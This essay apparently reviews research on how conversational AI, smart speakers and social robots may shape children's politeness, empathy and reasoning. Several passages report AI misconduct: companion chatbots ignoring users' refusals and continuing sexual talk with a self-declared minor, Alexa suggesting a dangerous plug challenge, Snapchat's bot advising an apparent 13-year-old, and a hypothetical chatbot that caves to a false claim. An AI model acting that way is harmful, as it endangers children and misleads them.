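If children keep one way of speaking for machines and another for people, rudeness to a smart speaker might not carry over to people. Young children can already adjust their speech to the listener. Hiniker and colleagues cite studies in which two-year-olds explained themselves differently to a parent and to an unfamiliar adult, and in which very young bilingual children switched languages to suit the listener. Preschoolers also phrase requests more or less directly depending on the other person's status.

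In linguistics, a register is a way of speaking that people use for one kind of listener or situation. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) looked for a register for technology in 49 Californian children aged 7 to 12 and 68 adults. On a video call, each participant read short sentences aloud to a researcher and to an Amazon Echo. Both followed the same script, which included staged mishearings of 4 of the 24 words.

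Children and adults both spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to the Echo. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, and raised it further after the device misheard them. If the analysis coded the two listeners in the usual way, the children's sentences lasted about 8 per cent longer for the Echo and were about a quarter of a semitone higher (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys). These differences were small but consistent.

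The children probably slowed down and raised their pitch to make themselves understood, as people do in a noisy room. Speech recognition fails more often with children than with adults. Roughly half of the participants at each age thought Alexa seemed at least a little like a real person, but this didn't explain the overall change in their voices.

The experiment measured pitch and length, and everyone read the same words, so the results aren't evidence about courtesy. They do show that children of this age talk differently to a smart speaker than to people, even when the two behave identically. Younger children may also talk differently to each, though the difference may run in another direction. Cohn and colleagues mention a German study in which five- and six-year-olds raised their pitch and volume more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant.

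Adults also choose their words differently for machines and for people. Coelho (2026) reports an experiment in which German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either another person or a robotic arm that seemed able to converse but was controlled by a hidden researcher. People gave the robot more direct orders and more stock "could you" requests. With a human partner, they asked more questions and softened their requests in subtler ways.

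Brigham Young University (BYU, 2019) surveyed and observed 274 adults and found no evidence that digital assistants were making them ruder to each other. But those adults had learned their manners long before they used a digital assistant. A child who has talked to a smart speaker since she was two is learning how to speak to machines and to people at the same time, and nobody has followed such children to see whether they keep the two ways of speaking separate.

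### Borrowed phrases

Children can pick up a machine's wording as well as its tone and courtesy, and some children in the "bungo" study repeated its wording unprompted. After twice getting his mother to speak faster, one boy began to talk slowly himself. When she said "bungo", he gave the cartoon characters' stock reply, "Thanks for the reminder; I'll speak faster."

*Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) studied this kind of borrowing with 86 children aged 3 to 8. The robot, Tega, was small and furry, and a researcher in the room operated it from behind a laptop. Tega chatted with each child for about 20 minutes and told a story containing some unusual words, and the child then retold the story.

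People who get on well tend to match each other's speech without noticing, which psychologists call entrainment. The robot Tega matched the speed, pitch and volume of some children's speech. Some children also heard a "backstory", in which the experimenter explained that Tega's ears were hidden under its fur and that it had trouble hearing. Tega later said that it needed help and practice.

Children who got both the matched voice and the backstory used more of the story's unusual words and repeated more of the robot's phrases. They were also more likely to see the robot as human-like and to do something it asked. Copying a machine's wording may thus depend partly on how well the child gets on with it, as it does with people. If so, a companion toy with a name and a personality would influence a child's speech more than a kitchen timer would.

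The experiment can't show that the phrases lasted or spread. It had a single session, only 20 children were in the group that had both features, and children retelling a story have a good reason to reuse its words. To find out whether children start to talk like their robot, researchers would have to record them with their friends the following week.

### Should children say "please" to a machine?

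One side in this dispute thinks courtesy to machines keeps up a good habit. Tom Williams's team connects it with the idea that a community keeps its values alive through small rituals, and that people shape their own character by performing them properly. On this view, saying "Excuse me" to a robot is worthwhile whether or not the robot can appreciate it. A writer for The Next Web welcomed Google's feature for another reason, that young users probably don't distinguish the Assistant's voice from a real person's as sharply as adults suppose.

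Opponents think such courtesy teaches children something false about what machines are. When a smart speaker thanks a child for asking nicely, the thanks imply that her manners pleased somebody. Hiniker and colleagues argue that designers should keep machines and people clearly distinct, for example by giving machines robotic voices and having them answer personal questions in ways that reflect what they are. As evidence, they cite children who protested when a parent behaved like a machine. "There is a very deep sense for kids that robots are not people", Hiniker told the University of Washington.

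Hiniker's team suggest that an agent could teach manners by introducing useful routines, such as softening a request, naming one's feelings or waiting for a gap in the conversation, which parents would then take up at home. A machine can teach a child how to speak to people without the child having to be polite to the machine.

Both sides tend to overlook that if children carried their manners over from machines to people, they would carry over good manners as well as bad. If children keep their manners for machines separate from their manners for people, shouting at a smart speaker does little harm, but saying "please" to it does little good either. A parent therefore can't easily dismiss the danger of rude habits and still count on polite ones to spread.

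People at home object to rudeness and welcome politeness, so they would tend to correct a rude habit that a child picked up from a machine and strengthen a polite one. That makes the politeness features a little more promising than the argument alone suggests, though most of the effect would come from family members, such as a grandmother, rather than from the machine.

It is also unclear whether courtesy misleads children into thinking that machines have minds. In the first of the Polish experiments, 33 per cent of the children who attributed less of a mind to the robot chose a command, compared with 17.8 per cent of those who attributed more. Courtesy was associated with belief in a mind, but the belief may well have come first. The adults in Lange's experiment said "please" more but thought the assistant deserved it less. The children in Jayathilake and Ma's review were polite to chatbots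 but could still know that these were machines.

Researchers could settle much of this with a six-month experiment in which they lend families smart speakers. Some speakers would insist on "please", some would praise it and some would ignore it. An observer who didn't know which kind a family had would visit at dinner and record how the child asked for things. The observer could also ask the child whether the speaker minds when people are rude to it, which would test the claim that courtesy towards machines misleads children.

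The reason parents give for saying "please" to a voice assistant may matter more than whether they require it. A child who is told that "please" is how her family asks for things has a reason to say it to both smart speakers and people. If she is told that Alexa likes it, that is untrue, and she may stop following the rule when she finds out.

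## Learning to understand and care about other people

A girl can say "please" to her grandmother without noticing that her grandmother is tired. Empathy takes more than manners, because she has to work out what the other person feels and care about it. Some researchers worry that conversational agents give children less practice at both.

### A partner who asks for nothing

Children get a lot of practice at understanding other people from falling out with each other. If two seven-year-olds both want to be the shopkeeper and one starts to sulk, the other has to work out why and offer her something, or the game ends. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), call this the "tug and tussle" of peer interaction and, following Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel, treat it as central to moral development. They imagine an eight-year-old whose best friend is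 a robot that fetches his water and plays whatever game he chooses. He would never have to give way to the robot, and they fear he would get used to being a master with a servant.

When a child plays shop with a chatbot, the chatbot doesn't need a turn as shopkeeper. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing*, a preprint, points out that lived experience and personal stakes don't shape what conversational AI tells a child. A friend who goes quiet, by contrast, usually has a reason the child can discover, such as a bad morning at home.

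Talking with a chatbot could harm children in two ways. It could replace time with friends, in which case the child would lose practice with other people however well the chatbot behaved. Or she could see her friends as much as before but start to expect them to be as patient as the chatbot.

Some young people describe both in themselves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user valued a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never wanted anything back. Another found that real people now had more trouble meeting the user's expectations, and a third was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to attachment and overuse, so the sample can't be used to estimate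 how common these experiences are.

Surveys give a broader but vaguer picture. Werdmuller (2026), in *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*, reports a Knight Foundation and Ipsos finding that 48 per cent of high-school-age chatbot users felt freer to speak to chatbots than to people they knew. His headline describes this as trust, but a teenager may speak freely to a chatbot because, unlike with her friends, she doesn't care what it thinks of her.

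Children have always spent hours with undemanding partners such as dolls and imaginary friends, though, and most parents don't see either as a threat to their child's kindness. Axios' *AI companions* (2026) calls the new products "the new imaginary friend". A patient chatbot could also help a shy child by letting her try out what she is afraid to say to a classmate.

The comparison with dolls is weaker than it looks, because a child has to supply the doll's side of the conversation herself. A child who decides that her doll is tired also has to decide what a tired doll would want. A chatbot supplies its own lines and leaves her less to imagine. Pets differ from chatbots because they have needs and feelings of their own. A dog wants its walk and may growl if somebody pulls its tail. Television characters talk to children too, but as Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's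 relationships* notes, they can't answer a particular child, remember her or seem to return her affection. These differences are good reasons to study chatbots separately, but they don't show that chatbots are worse for empathy than dolls.

The toys now on sale aren't always patient listeners. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre of the University of Cambridge spent a year studying children under five with generative AI toys. According to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), the toys could support language development but often did badly at pretend play, misunderstood children and reacted inappropriately to their emotions. People misread children too, but a friend who has said the wrong thing can usually see it in the child's face, and then the two have to sort it out.

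### Asking a machine about people

Children may also learn about other people by asking a machine to explain them. Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University in Sweden tested whom children would rather ask. They published the experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail.

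Seventy children took part, half aged six and half aged eight. Each child's parent waited in a nearby room, reachable by smartphone. ChatGPT spoke through an iPad in an animated voice called Breeze. The child chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do. For each of 21 questions, the child then chose whether their parent or ChatGPT should answer, and only the one they chose did.

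Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as her first word as a baby. The remaining seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The researchers scored each set from −7 (the child always chose the parent) to +7 (the child always chose ChatGPT). The table also converts the average scores into choices.

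| Questions about | Score, age 6 | ChatGPT chosen, age 6 | Score, age 8 | ChatGPT chosen, age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 4.6 of 7 | 2.09 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Other people | 2.74 | 4.9 of 7 | 2.83 | 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | 2.2 of 7 | −4.26 | 1.4 of 7 |

The researchers had expected children to prefer ChatGPT for questions about facts and parents for questions about the child's own life. They made no prediction about questions on other people. Children chose ChatGPT for these about as often as for facts, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant.

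Eighty-two per cent of the children, and 94 per cent of the eight-year-olds, said ChatGPT could make mistakes. Yet only one of the 35 eight-year-olds thought their parent knew more than ChatGPT overall. One child said the AI knew more about everything, "but my mom knows more about me."

The children had just been playing with the talking iPad, and it was probably more fun than talking to their mother on the phone. Astor and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and the extra practice may have favoured ChatGPT. Novelty alone can't explain why children turned to their parents with questions about their own lives, but ChatGPT couldn't have known answers such as their first words. All of these results would also fit children choosing the new machine whenever it had some chance of knowing the answer. The researchers didn't ask the children for their reasons. They also tested only one AI system,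 in one Swedish university city, and saw the two age groups at different times.

The example about the staring person only mentions "someone", so it leaves out a parent's knowledge of the person involved. A mother who hears that it was Elsa from next door may know that Elsa is shy or has lost her glasses. I expect parents to do better on questions about people they and the child both know, which are the questions that come up on the way home from school.

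Other studies suggest that children distinguish social questions from factual ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that children trusted voice assistants more than people, but were more willing to ask them about nature than about social matters. In the study by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, children preferred a robot that thinks to one that has emotions, but only for factual questions, and older children made this distinction more clearly. ChatGPT may have done better on social questions because it chats like a person, whereas the older assistants mostly recited information.

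Children's preference for machines as a source of facts is better established. Girouard and Gelman write in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend.

Astor and colleagues are more concerned that children who ask AI about people may learn its concepts along with its answers. A chatbot might explain a quiet friend by saying that she "needs space", while a grandmother would say the friend is in a mood and will be fine after lunch. A child who hears one kind of explanation often enough may start to see her friends that way. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment measured only whom children asked. Researchers could test it by recording how children explain other people's behaviour after some weeks of asking a chatbot.

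### A chatbot that is proud of you

The style of a chatbot's answer may matter as much as its content. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short chats, in random order, in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

In one chat, the chatbot has a "relational" style. It says it cares, is proud of the pupil and will always be there to listen. In the other, it has a "transparent" style. It tells the pupil that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience. Both pupils eventually decide to say something to the group.

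| Preferred style | Adolescents (253) | Parents (264) |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These figures leave out 31 adolescents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. With them included, about 60 per cent preferred the relational style. On five-point scales, adolescents also rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.0 against 3.3), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8).

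Adolescents probably found the warmer, relational chatbot more helpful than the transparent one, which was plain about being a machine. Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that adolescents found the two similarly helpful, which would mean that a chatbot can be plain about being a machine with little downside, but their figures don't support this well. The relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a bigger gap than the one they accept as real for trust. The p-value of .082 for helpfulness comes from a model that also adjusts for characteristics of the adolescents. Given how much the ratings varied, a simple paired comparison of the averages would find a clear difference.

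Adolescents who preferred the relational style were, on average, having a harder time than those who preferred the transparent one. On health questionnaires where the average young person scores 50 and about two-thirds score between 40 and 60, their family relationships, as rated by their parents, averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9 for the transparent group. Their anxiety scores averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9. They also reported more stress, but the groups didn't differ reliably in depressive symptoms. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, and preference accounted for around 5 per cent of the variation in family relationships and in anxiety. The study can't show whether unhappy adolescents seek out warm chatbots or whether using such chatbots contributes to their problems.

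The participants read somebody else's chat instead of having their own, and the two chats differed in more than honesty. The transparent chatbot called itself "it" and cited research to an upset child. Some participants may have disliked its stiff tone rather than its admission that AI lacks feelings. A third chat, in which a chatbot admitted to being a machine in warm, ordinary language, would have helped separate these two reactions.

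Only the transparent chatbot considered the classmates' side. It suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to. The relational chatbot said it hated what had happened to the pupil and never raised what the others might have been thinking. An upset child needs sympathy, but a good friend or parent will often go on to talk about how the other children saw it. Adolescents who choose chatbots that take their side may hear less about anyone else's. Nobody asked the readers what they thought of the classmates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the omission made a difference.

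Pilyoung Kim, who led the study, described a worse case to Axios, in which AI tells a child that it understands her better than her brother does. This leaves out the brother's point of view and also gives her a reason not to ask him for it.

### Robovie and the closet

Machines can also be built to make demands. In 2012, Kahn and colleagues tested how 90 American children aged 9, 12 and 15 would treat a humanoid robot that objected to unfair treatment. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, Robovie. For about 15 minutes, Robovie showed each child an aquarium, asked for help with a ball in its way, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Ninety-four per cent of the children hugged it.

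Then another experimenter interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and told the robot to go into a closet. Robovie said that this wasn't fair and that its feelings were hurt. As she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of the dark. The first experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes, using questions much like Turiel's.

Overall, 54 per cent of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person and none for a broom. Turiel's full test also covers whether the child thinks the act would be wrong in other countries, and the child's reasons. By that test, 31 per cent of the children made a moral judgement about Robovie and 74 per cent made one about a person.

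| Children's answers | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I would need to comfort it if it said it was sad | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| It was wrong to stop its turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It should be paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |
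| Nobody may sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% |

Most children thought the robot Robovie deserved its turn, but hardly any objected to someone selling it. The 15-year-olds granted it less moral standing than the 9- and 12-year-olds, who didn't differ reliably from each other. Most 15-year-olds still said it could be their friend. The study included no adults, so we can't tell whether scepticism keeps increasing with age or is unusually high at 15.

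The children could have been playing along, as they would with a puppet. Kahn and colleagues doubt this, because most children kept to their views through a long interview in which the experimenter sometimes challenged them. They also cite a study by team member Rachel Severson of how children aged 7 and 10 responded to a robot dinosaur. Children who said that a stuffed dog had feelings tended to admit that they had to pretend, but those who said the same of the robot did not.

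Caring about Robovie took little skill because it announced every feeling it was supposed to have, whereas a child whose friend has gone quiet has to work out what the friend is feeling. Some children did notice feelings that Robovie hadn't announced, though. When it wrongly called their shoes orange, 37 per cent of those who didn't correct it explained that they were being polite or that the moment was awkward. The study didn't test whether meeting Robovie made children kinder to people.

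Kahn and colleagues recognise that the experiment leaves designers with an awkward choice. A robot that puts up with anything may teach a child that she can treat a companion however she likes. Designers could instead make the robot protest, which gives her somebody to consider, but it would then be claiming feelings that Kahn and colleagues think it doesn't have.

Robovie also had a human operator who understood what the children said. The University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who tried out AI toys together. They began with friendly questions, such as asking the toy's name. After the conversations broke down, they called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. This suggests that the sympathy Robovie received depended partly on how well the conversation went, although these eight children were egging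 each other on, and a child alone with her own toy might treat it differently.

### Sympathetic words

Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher then at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2024 that language models have an "empathy gap". A model can produce sympathetic sentences because it has learned from many of them, but it doesn't understand a child's feelings or situation as a caring adult would. Children are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as a confidant, and its friendly manner encourages this. They may therefore tell it about serious problems, the situations in which it is most likely to respond badly, and rely on its replies.

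Kurian cites a 2021 incident in which Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Kurian also cites a case in which Snapchat's chatbot advised adults posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lose her virginity to a 31-year-old man.

Neither example quite shows a failure of empathy. Alexa found its "challenge" on a web page and did not recognize the danger, and Snapchat's chatbot missed an age difference that should have been alarming. Better models and filters can prevent many such errors. Products already vary a good deal in how they respond to distressed children. Goldsmiths' *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?* reports that some chatbots answer much as a tool would, while others behave like emotionally immersive companions.

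But a more capable model wouldn't address the other half of Kurian's argument, which is about what the child believes. As chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, children have fewer chances to notice that they aren't confiding in a person. Şahin, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, draws on Kurian to argue that general safety measures aren't enough and that children need systems suited to their stage of development.

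Kurian's argument is mainly about keeping children safe, but it also has a consequence for how they learn to care about others. A friend who says she is sorry you were left out may also save you a seat at lunch the next day, while a chatbot can only say it is sorry. A child who gets much of her comfort from chatbots might come to think that caring means finding the right words, and might offer her friends words when they need company. Nobody seems to have tested this, and most children have parents and friends who show them otherwise every day.

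### Practising on a machine

The best evidence that machines can improve how children deal with people comes from autistic children. In 2018, Brian Scassellati of Yale University and his colleagues reported lending a robot for a month to the families of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Each child worked with the robot and a caregiver for half an hour a day on stories about emotions and games that involved taking another person's point of view. The robot adjusted the difficulty to how well the child was doing and demonstrated social behaviour such as looking at the person it was talking to.

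The researchers then tested the children with an adult, without the robot. The children had improved at joint attention, attending to the same thing as another person and knowing that you both are. Caregivers also reported that the children communicated more and needed less prompting. These gains carried over to interactions with people, which few studies of children and machines have measured.

However, the study had no comparison group without a robot, and the caregiver was there throughout. Half an hour a day of games with an attentive parent might help a child even without the robot. Joint attention is also a foundation for understanding people, but it does not amount to caring about them. A result from autistic children in a structured programme may not hold for other children chatting with a toy.

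In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe a practice system they built for children without a diagnosis. It looks like a WhatsApp group in which two simulated children, Sagi and Reut, are quarrelling because Sagi wants only boys at his birthday party, although Reut is his friend. The child joins the conversation, and a mentor called Lilo comments on the child's messages with traffic lights: red to stop, yellow to think about the other side, and green for a good move. A separate language model reads every message, decides who replies and sets how stubborn the characters are.

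Twenty-eight Israeli children aged 9 to 11 tried it once, for about 18 minutes on average. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how well they could cope with unpleasant messages.

- For messages aimed at themselves, the average rose from 4.85 to 5.77.
- For messages aimed at another child, it rose from 4.58 to 5.38.
- The children didn't find it reliably easier to recognise unpleasant behaviour, and the strategies they said they would use hardly changed.

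The children felt more capable but planned to do much the same things as before. They gave the second set of ratings aloud to the experimenter who had just shown them the system, which may have raised the scores. There was no comparison group, and nobody observed the children in a real group chat afterwards. One girl said she had failed to make peace between her friends that day, but thought she had learned how to do it better by helping "at least someone who isn't real".

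Lilo shows that a simulated partner can be demanding. Reut gets hurt, Sagi refuses to back down, and the child has to deal with both. Children also valued being able to make mistakes with simulated partners, because classmates can still hold a bad message against them a week later.

The simulation is gentler than a playground in two respects, though. After two or three good messages in a row, the system makes the characters more willing to compromise, while real children sometimes stay angry whatever you say. And if a child types something cruel, the system blocks the message before Sagi or Reut can react. The mentor corrects the child, but the child never sees Reut hurt. It may be sensible to spare a nine-year-old that sight, but seeing someone hurt is also how children learn what an insult does.

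Real children can also be less accepting than the characters. One girl used the word "empathetic" in the chat, and the characters accepted it. She said her friends would have told her she sounded grown-up.

There is better evidence that adults can transfer such practice to people. Elbaum and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which adults rehearsed conflicts with a language model. In an actual conflict afterwards, they used more cooperative strategies than a control group given teaching materials instead. Researchers could run a similar trial with children and ask their classmates, who wouldn't know which children had practised, whether anyone had become easier to get along with.

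### Romance and refusal

Teenagers learn about romance partly by trying things and seeing how the other person reacts. Some rehearse with an AI companion, which can play a girlfriend or boyfriend at any hour. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user said that practising romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another had worked out what they did and didn't want from a relationship.

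Other posts describe companion chatbots that ignored refusals. One user told a chatbot that they were underage, and it kept using sexual language. Another told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Some users set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. A few resorted to editing the chatbot's messages.

Namvarpour and colleagues fear that such exchanges teach teenagers to see consent as negotiable. Many people independently described similar behaviour, so the posts are reasonable evidence that companions behaved this way with some users, but poor evidence of how often it happened. The researchers inferred ages from the text, so some writers may have been adults. The researchers also paraphrased the quotations to protect the writers.

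The posts don't show whether teenagers learn anything about consent from this. The users who complained had recognised that something was wrong, which suggests that they had kept their own standards. I would worry more about a younger teenager who has no experience to compare it with and doesn't complain. To find out what teenagers learn, researchers would have to measure their views on consent before and after months of using companions, and nobody appears to have done so.

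Consent also requires people to accept a refusal. An AI companion that agrees to everything gives a teenager no practice at hearing "no", and if the teenager can rewrite the companion's lines, they can delete any refusal. This risk gets less attention than unwanted sexual messages, perhaps because the user enjoys the conversation and has no reason to post about it.

Some companions also act hurt when the user leaves. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although they knew it wasn't real. Critics of undemanding machines want children to practise this kind of consideration for a partner's feelings, but here it was keeping the user away from a person.

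Romance may be a small part of what teenagers do with these products. In Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?*, researchers who studied young users describe much creative and playful experimenting, and regret that a ban meant to protect teenagers has ended that too. A teenager who writes a vampire love story with a chatbot may learn no more from it about real relationships than she would from a novel, although the chatbot, unlike a novel, responds when she tells it to stop.

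## Learning how to reason, doubt and disagree

A girl who tells her grandmother that whales are fish will probably hear that they aren't, and why. If she insists, her grandmother may explain again, look it up or admit that she isn't sure. The girl learns about whales and sees how a person handles a disagreement.

In discussions, people expect each other to give reasons, say when they don't know, change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and disagree without contempt. These expectations are social norms, like asking nicely, because people enforce them. For example, a child who asks her brother "How do you know?" is enforcing the norm of giving reasons.

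Every reply from a conversational agent sets a good or bad example of these norms. A chatbot that answers "Whales are mammals, because they breathe air and feed their young on milk" gives reasons for its claim. If a child replies "No, they're fish" and the chatbot apologises and agrees, it has changed its answer without any new evidence. A scripted smart speaker reads out well-established and doubtful claims in the same tone, and it can't defend either. It readily answers "I don't know", but only because it has found no match for the question.

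No published experiment seems to have tested whether children adopt a chatbot's habits of argument. The closest evidence comes from studies of robots that displayed an attitude to learning.

### Robots that like a challenge

In *Can Children Catch Curiosity from a Social Robot?*, Gordon, Breazeal and Engel (2015) had young children play an educational tablet game with a robot. For some children, the robot acted curious. It expressed excitement about learning new things, wondered aloud what else they could explore and challenged the child. Other children played with a robot that didn't act curious, or with a curious character that existed only on the tablet.

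Children who had played with the curious robot afterwards did more free exploration and were more willing to choose something uncertain than children who had played with the incurious one, but they asked no more questions. MIT Media Lab's summary, *Parle*, suggests this was because the robot had explored and sought out uncertainty but had never asked a question itself.

If that is right, the children copied particular behaviours rather than adopting a general attitude. A chatbot that patiently explains everything but never asks a child how she knows something might then teach her to explain but not to ask. This interpretation was proposed after the result was known, though, and testing it would require another robot that asks questions but doesn't explore.

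Another way to get children asking questions is to prompt them. Ceha et al. (2019) describe a study by Shiomi and colleagues in which a robot asked schoolchildren to explain parts of the day's science lesson and asked whether they had any questions. Children who asked the robot about science were more likely to be rated curious on a questionnaire. But curious children presumably ask more questions anyway, so this doesn't show that the robot made them curious.

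Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer*, tried to pass on a "growth mindset", the psychologist Carol Dweck's term for the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort. She calls the belief that they can't a "fixed mindset". This matters for reasoning because a child who thinks a mistake proves she is stupid has a good motive for not admitting it.

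Forty children aged five to nine took turns at tangram puzzles with Tega, the furry robot from Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's storytelling study. This time it ran without an operator. For half the children, it chose harder puzzles where possible and made remarks such as "I'm not afraid of a challenge. I like it!" For the other half, it chose puzzles no harder than the child's and made mostly neutral comments such as "I solved the puzzle."

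Before and after the game, the children met two cartoon siblings, Buffy and Fluffy, who made ten pairs of statements. For example, one sibling might like school because they were good at the work, and the other because they were getting better at it. For each pair, the children picked the sibling who was more like them. The table shows the average number of growth-mindset choices out of ten for the 33 children who completed both tests.

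| Robot | Before the game | After the game | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth mindset (16 children) | 7.63 | 8.06 | +0.43 |
| Neutral (17 children) | 6.94 | 6.59 | −0.35 |

After the game, the groups differed by about one and a half statements (p = .01), but nearly half of that gap existed before the children met the robot. Comparing how much each group changed is fairer, and that difference is about 0.8 of a statement, which is only just statistically significant (p = .045).

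The researchers also gave the children a difficult puzzle with no time limit and recorded the time between moves. Children with the neutral robot tended to slow down as they went on, while those with the growth-mindset robot kept a steady pace on average. The difference was fairly large by the standards of psychology (Cohen's d = 0.74). But the growth-mindset robot sat beside the children and praised their hard work as they worked on the puzzle, and people often keep going while somebody encourages them.

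That praise also makes it hard to say what the children learned from. Tega set an example by choosing hard puzzles, but it also told the child "you tried very hard. That's what matters." Earlier research cited by Park and colleagues found that children become more persistent when a person praises their effort. The children may therefore have responded to the praise more than to the example. They also didn't see the two robots as very different, giving the growth-mindset version a median rating of 28 and the neutral one 26.5 on a ten-question scale of how growth-minded Tega was.

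*Social Robots as Creativity Eliciting Agents* (Safinah Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised trials on creativity, in which 169 children aged 5 to 10 played with Jibo, a small table-top robot. In a drawing game and a game of writing captions for odd doodles, children produced more creative work with a robot that was itself creative than with one that wasn't. In a building task, children whose robot asked questions, posed challenges and encouraged them had more ideas, and more original ones, than children whose robot did none of this. All the differences were statistically significant, but they describe what children did while they were with the robot.

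Only the mindset and curiosity experiments tested children after the game with the robot ended, and they did so during the same visit. The MIT Media Lab, where the robots came from, also planned a longer study of curiosity and mindset. The experiments suggest that a machine can nudge how a child approaches a task for some minutes. Concluding that a year of conversations would make the child more open-minded at home requires a further assumption.

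### Sounding sure and being right

Saying "I think so, but I'm not certain" follows one of the better norms of reasoning, but young children don't reward it much.

*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, a 2011 paper by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, compared adults with children aged five and six. Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches their chance of being right. Someone who says "definitely" only when she is nearly always right, and "maybe" when she is right half the time, is better calibrated than someone who is right just as often but always says "definitely". Both adults and children took account of how confident and how accurate a speaker was, but only the adults judged a speaker less favorably for poor calibration. Adults who had to do another task at the same time also had trouble taking calibration into account, so it may be too much for a five-year-old to keep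 track of.

In *The Better Part of Not Knowing* (2016), Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues had adults and children compare two people's responses to questions nobody could answer, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. One person gave an exact answer, and the other admitted not knowing. Adults and children older than nine thought the person who admitted ignorance was the better expert. Children of five and six overwhelmingly preferred the one who gave an exact answer.

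Both studies used human speakers, but they suggest that a six-year-old may think a chatbot that admits doubt knows less than one that invents a figure. A ten-year-old is more likely to see that the doubt was sensible. Younger children can still learn to say "I don't know" from a chatbot, since a child may copy a phrase before she understands why it is a good one. But if a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase could stop meaning anything to her, because it doesn't help her tell the doubtful answers from the reliable ones.

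The experiments on selective trust showed that children lose trust in speakers whose mistakes they recognise. But a child usually asks a chatbot about things she doesn't know, so she can rarely tell when it is wrong.

Most of the Swedish children who chose between ChatGPT and a parent said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but children who know this may still not notice a mistake. Few children questioned the accuracy of what AI produced in research that Ofcom published earlier in 2026, according to the technology news site Digit.fyi. The test in which secondary-school pupils argued about geometry with a robot was more direct, though small, and most of the pupils gave in to the robot's wrong answer.

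Ofcom's finding describes what children generally said or did, and some may have had no reason to doubt the answers they got. To measure how well children detect errors, researchers would have to plant some. They could give children of different ages a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong, sometimes about things the child has just learned at school, and count how many mistakes each child questions. Varying the chatbot's tone would show whether a confident mistake is harder to catch than a hesitant one.

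### "Because I said so"

When a child misbehaves, a parent can threaten punishment or explain how the act affects somebody else. A father whose son has snatched a toy can say "Give it back or you'll go to your room", or he can say "Look, she's crying because she was still playing with it." The psychologist Martin Hoffman called the first approach power assertion and the second induction.

In a 1967 study of American twelve-year-olds, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children whose mothers often used induction tended to show more advanced moral development, for example by feeling guilty about harm they had caused. Frequent power assertion was associated with weaker moral development. Julia Krevans and John Gibbs reported in 1996 that children whose parents used more induction were more empathic and more helpful.

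Hoffman argues that a child needs to feel enough pressure to listen, but not so much that she thinks only about the punishment. An adult's explanation then directs her attention to the other child's distress and her part in causing it. She later remembers the reason better than the telling-off, and comes to feel that it is her own.

These studies are correlational, and children's behaviour may shape their parents' discipline, since a calm, considerate child is easier to reason with than an aggressive one. Parents who explain things may also differ in other ways, such as having more time or passing on a gentler temperament. Hoffman and Saltzstein found few such links among working-class families, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

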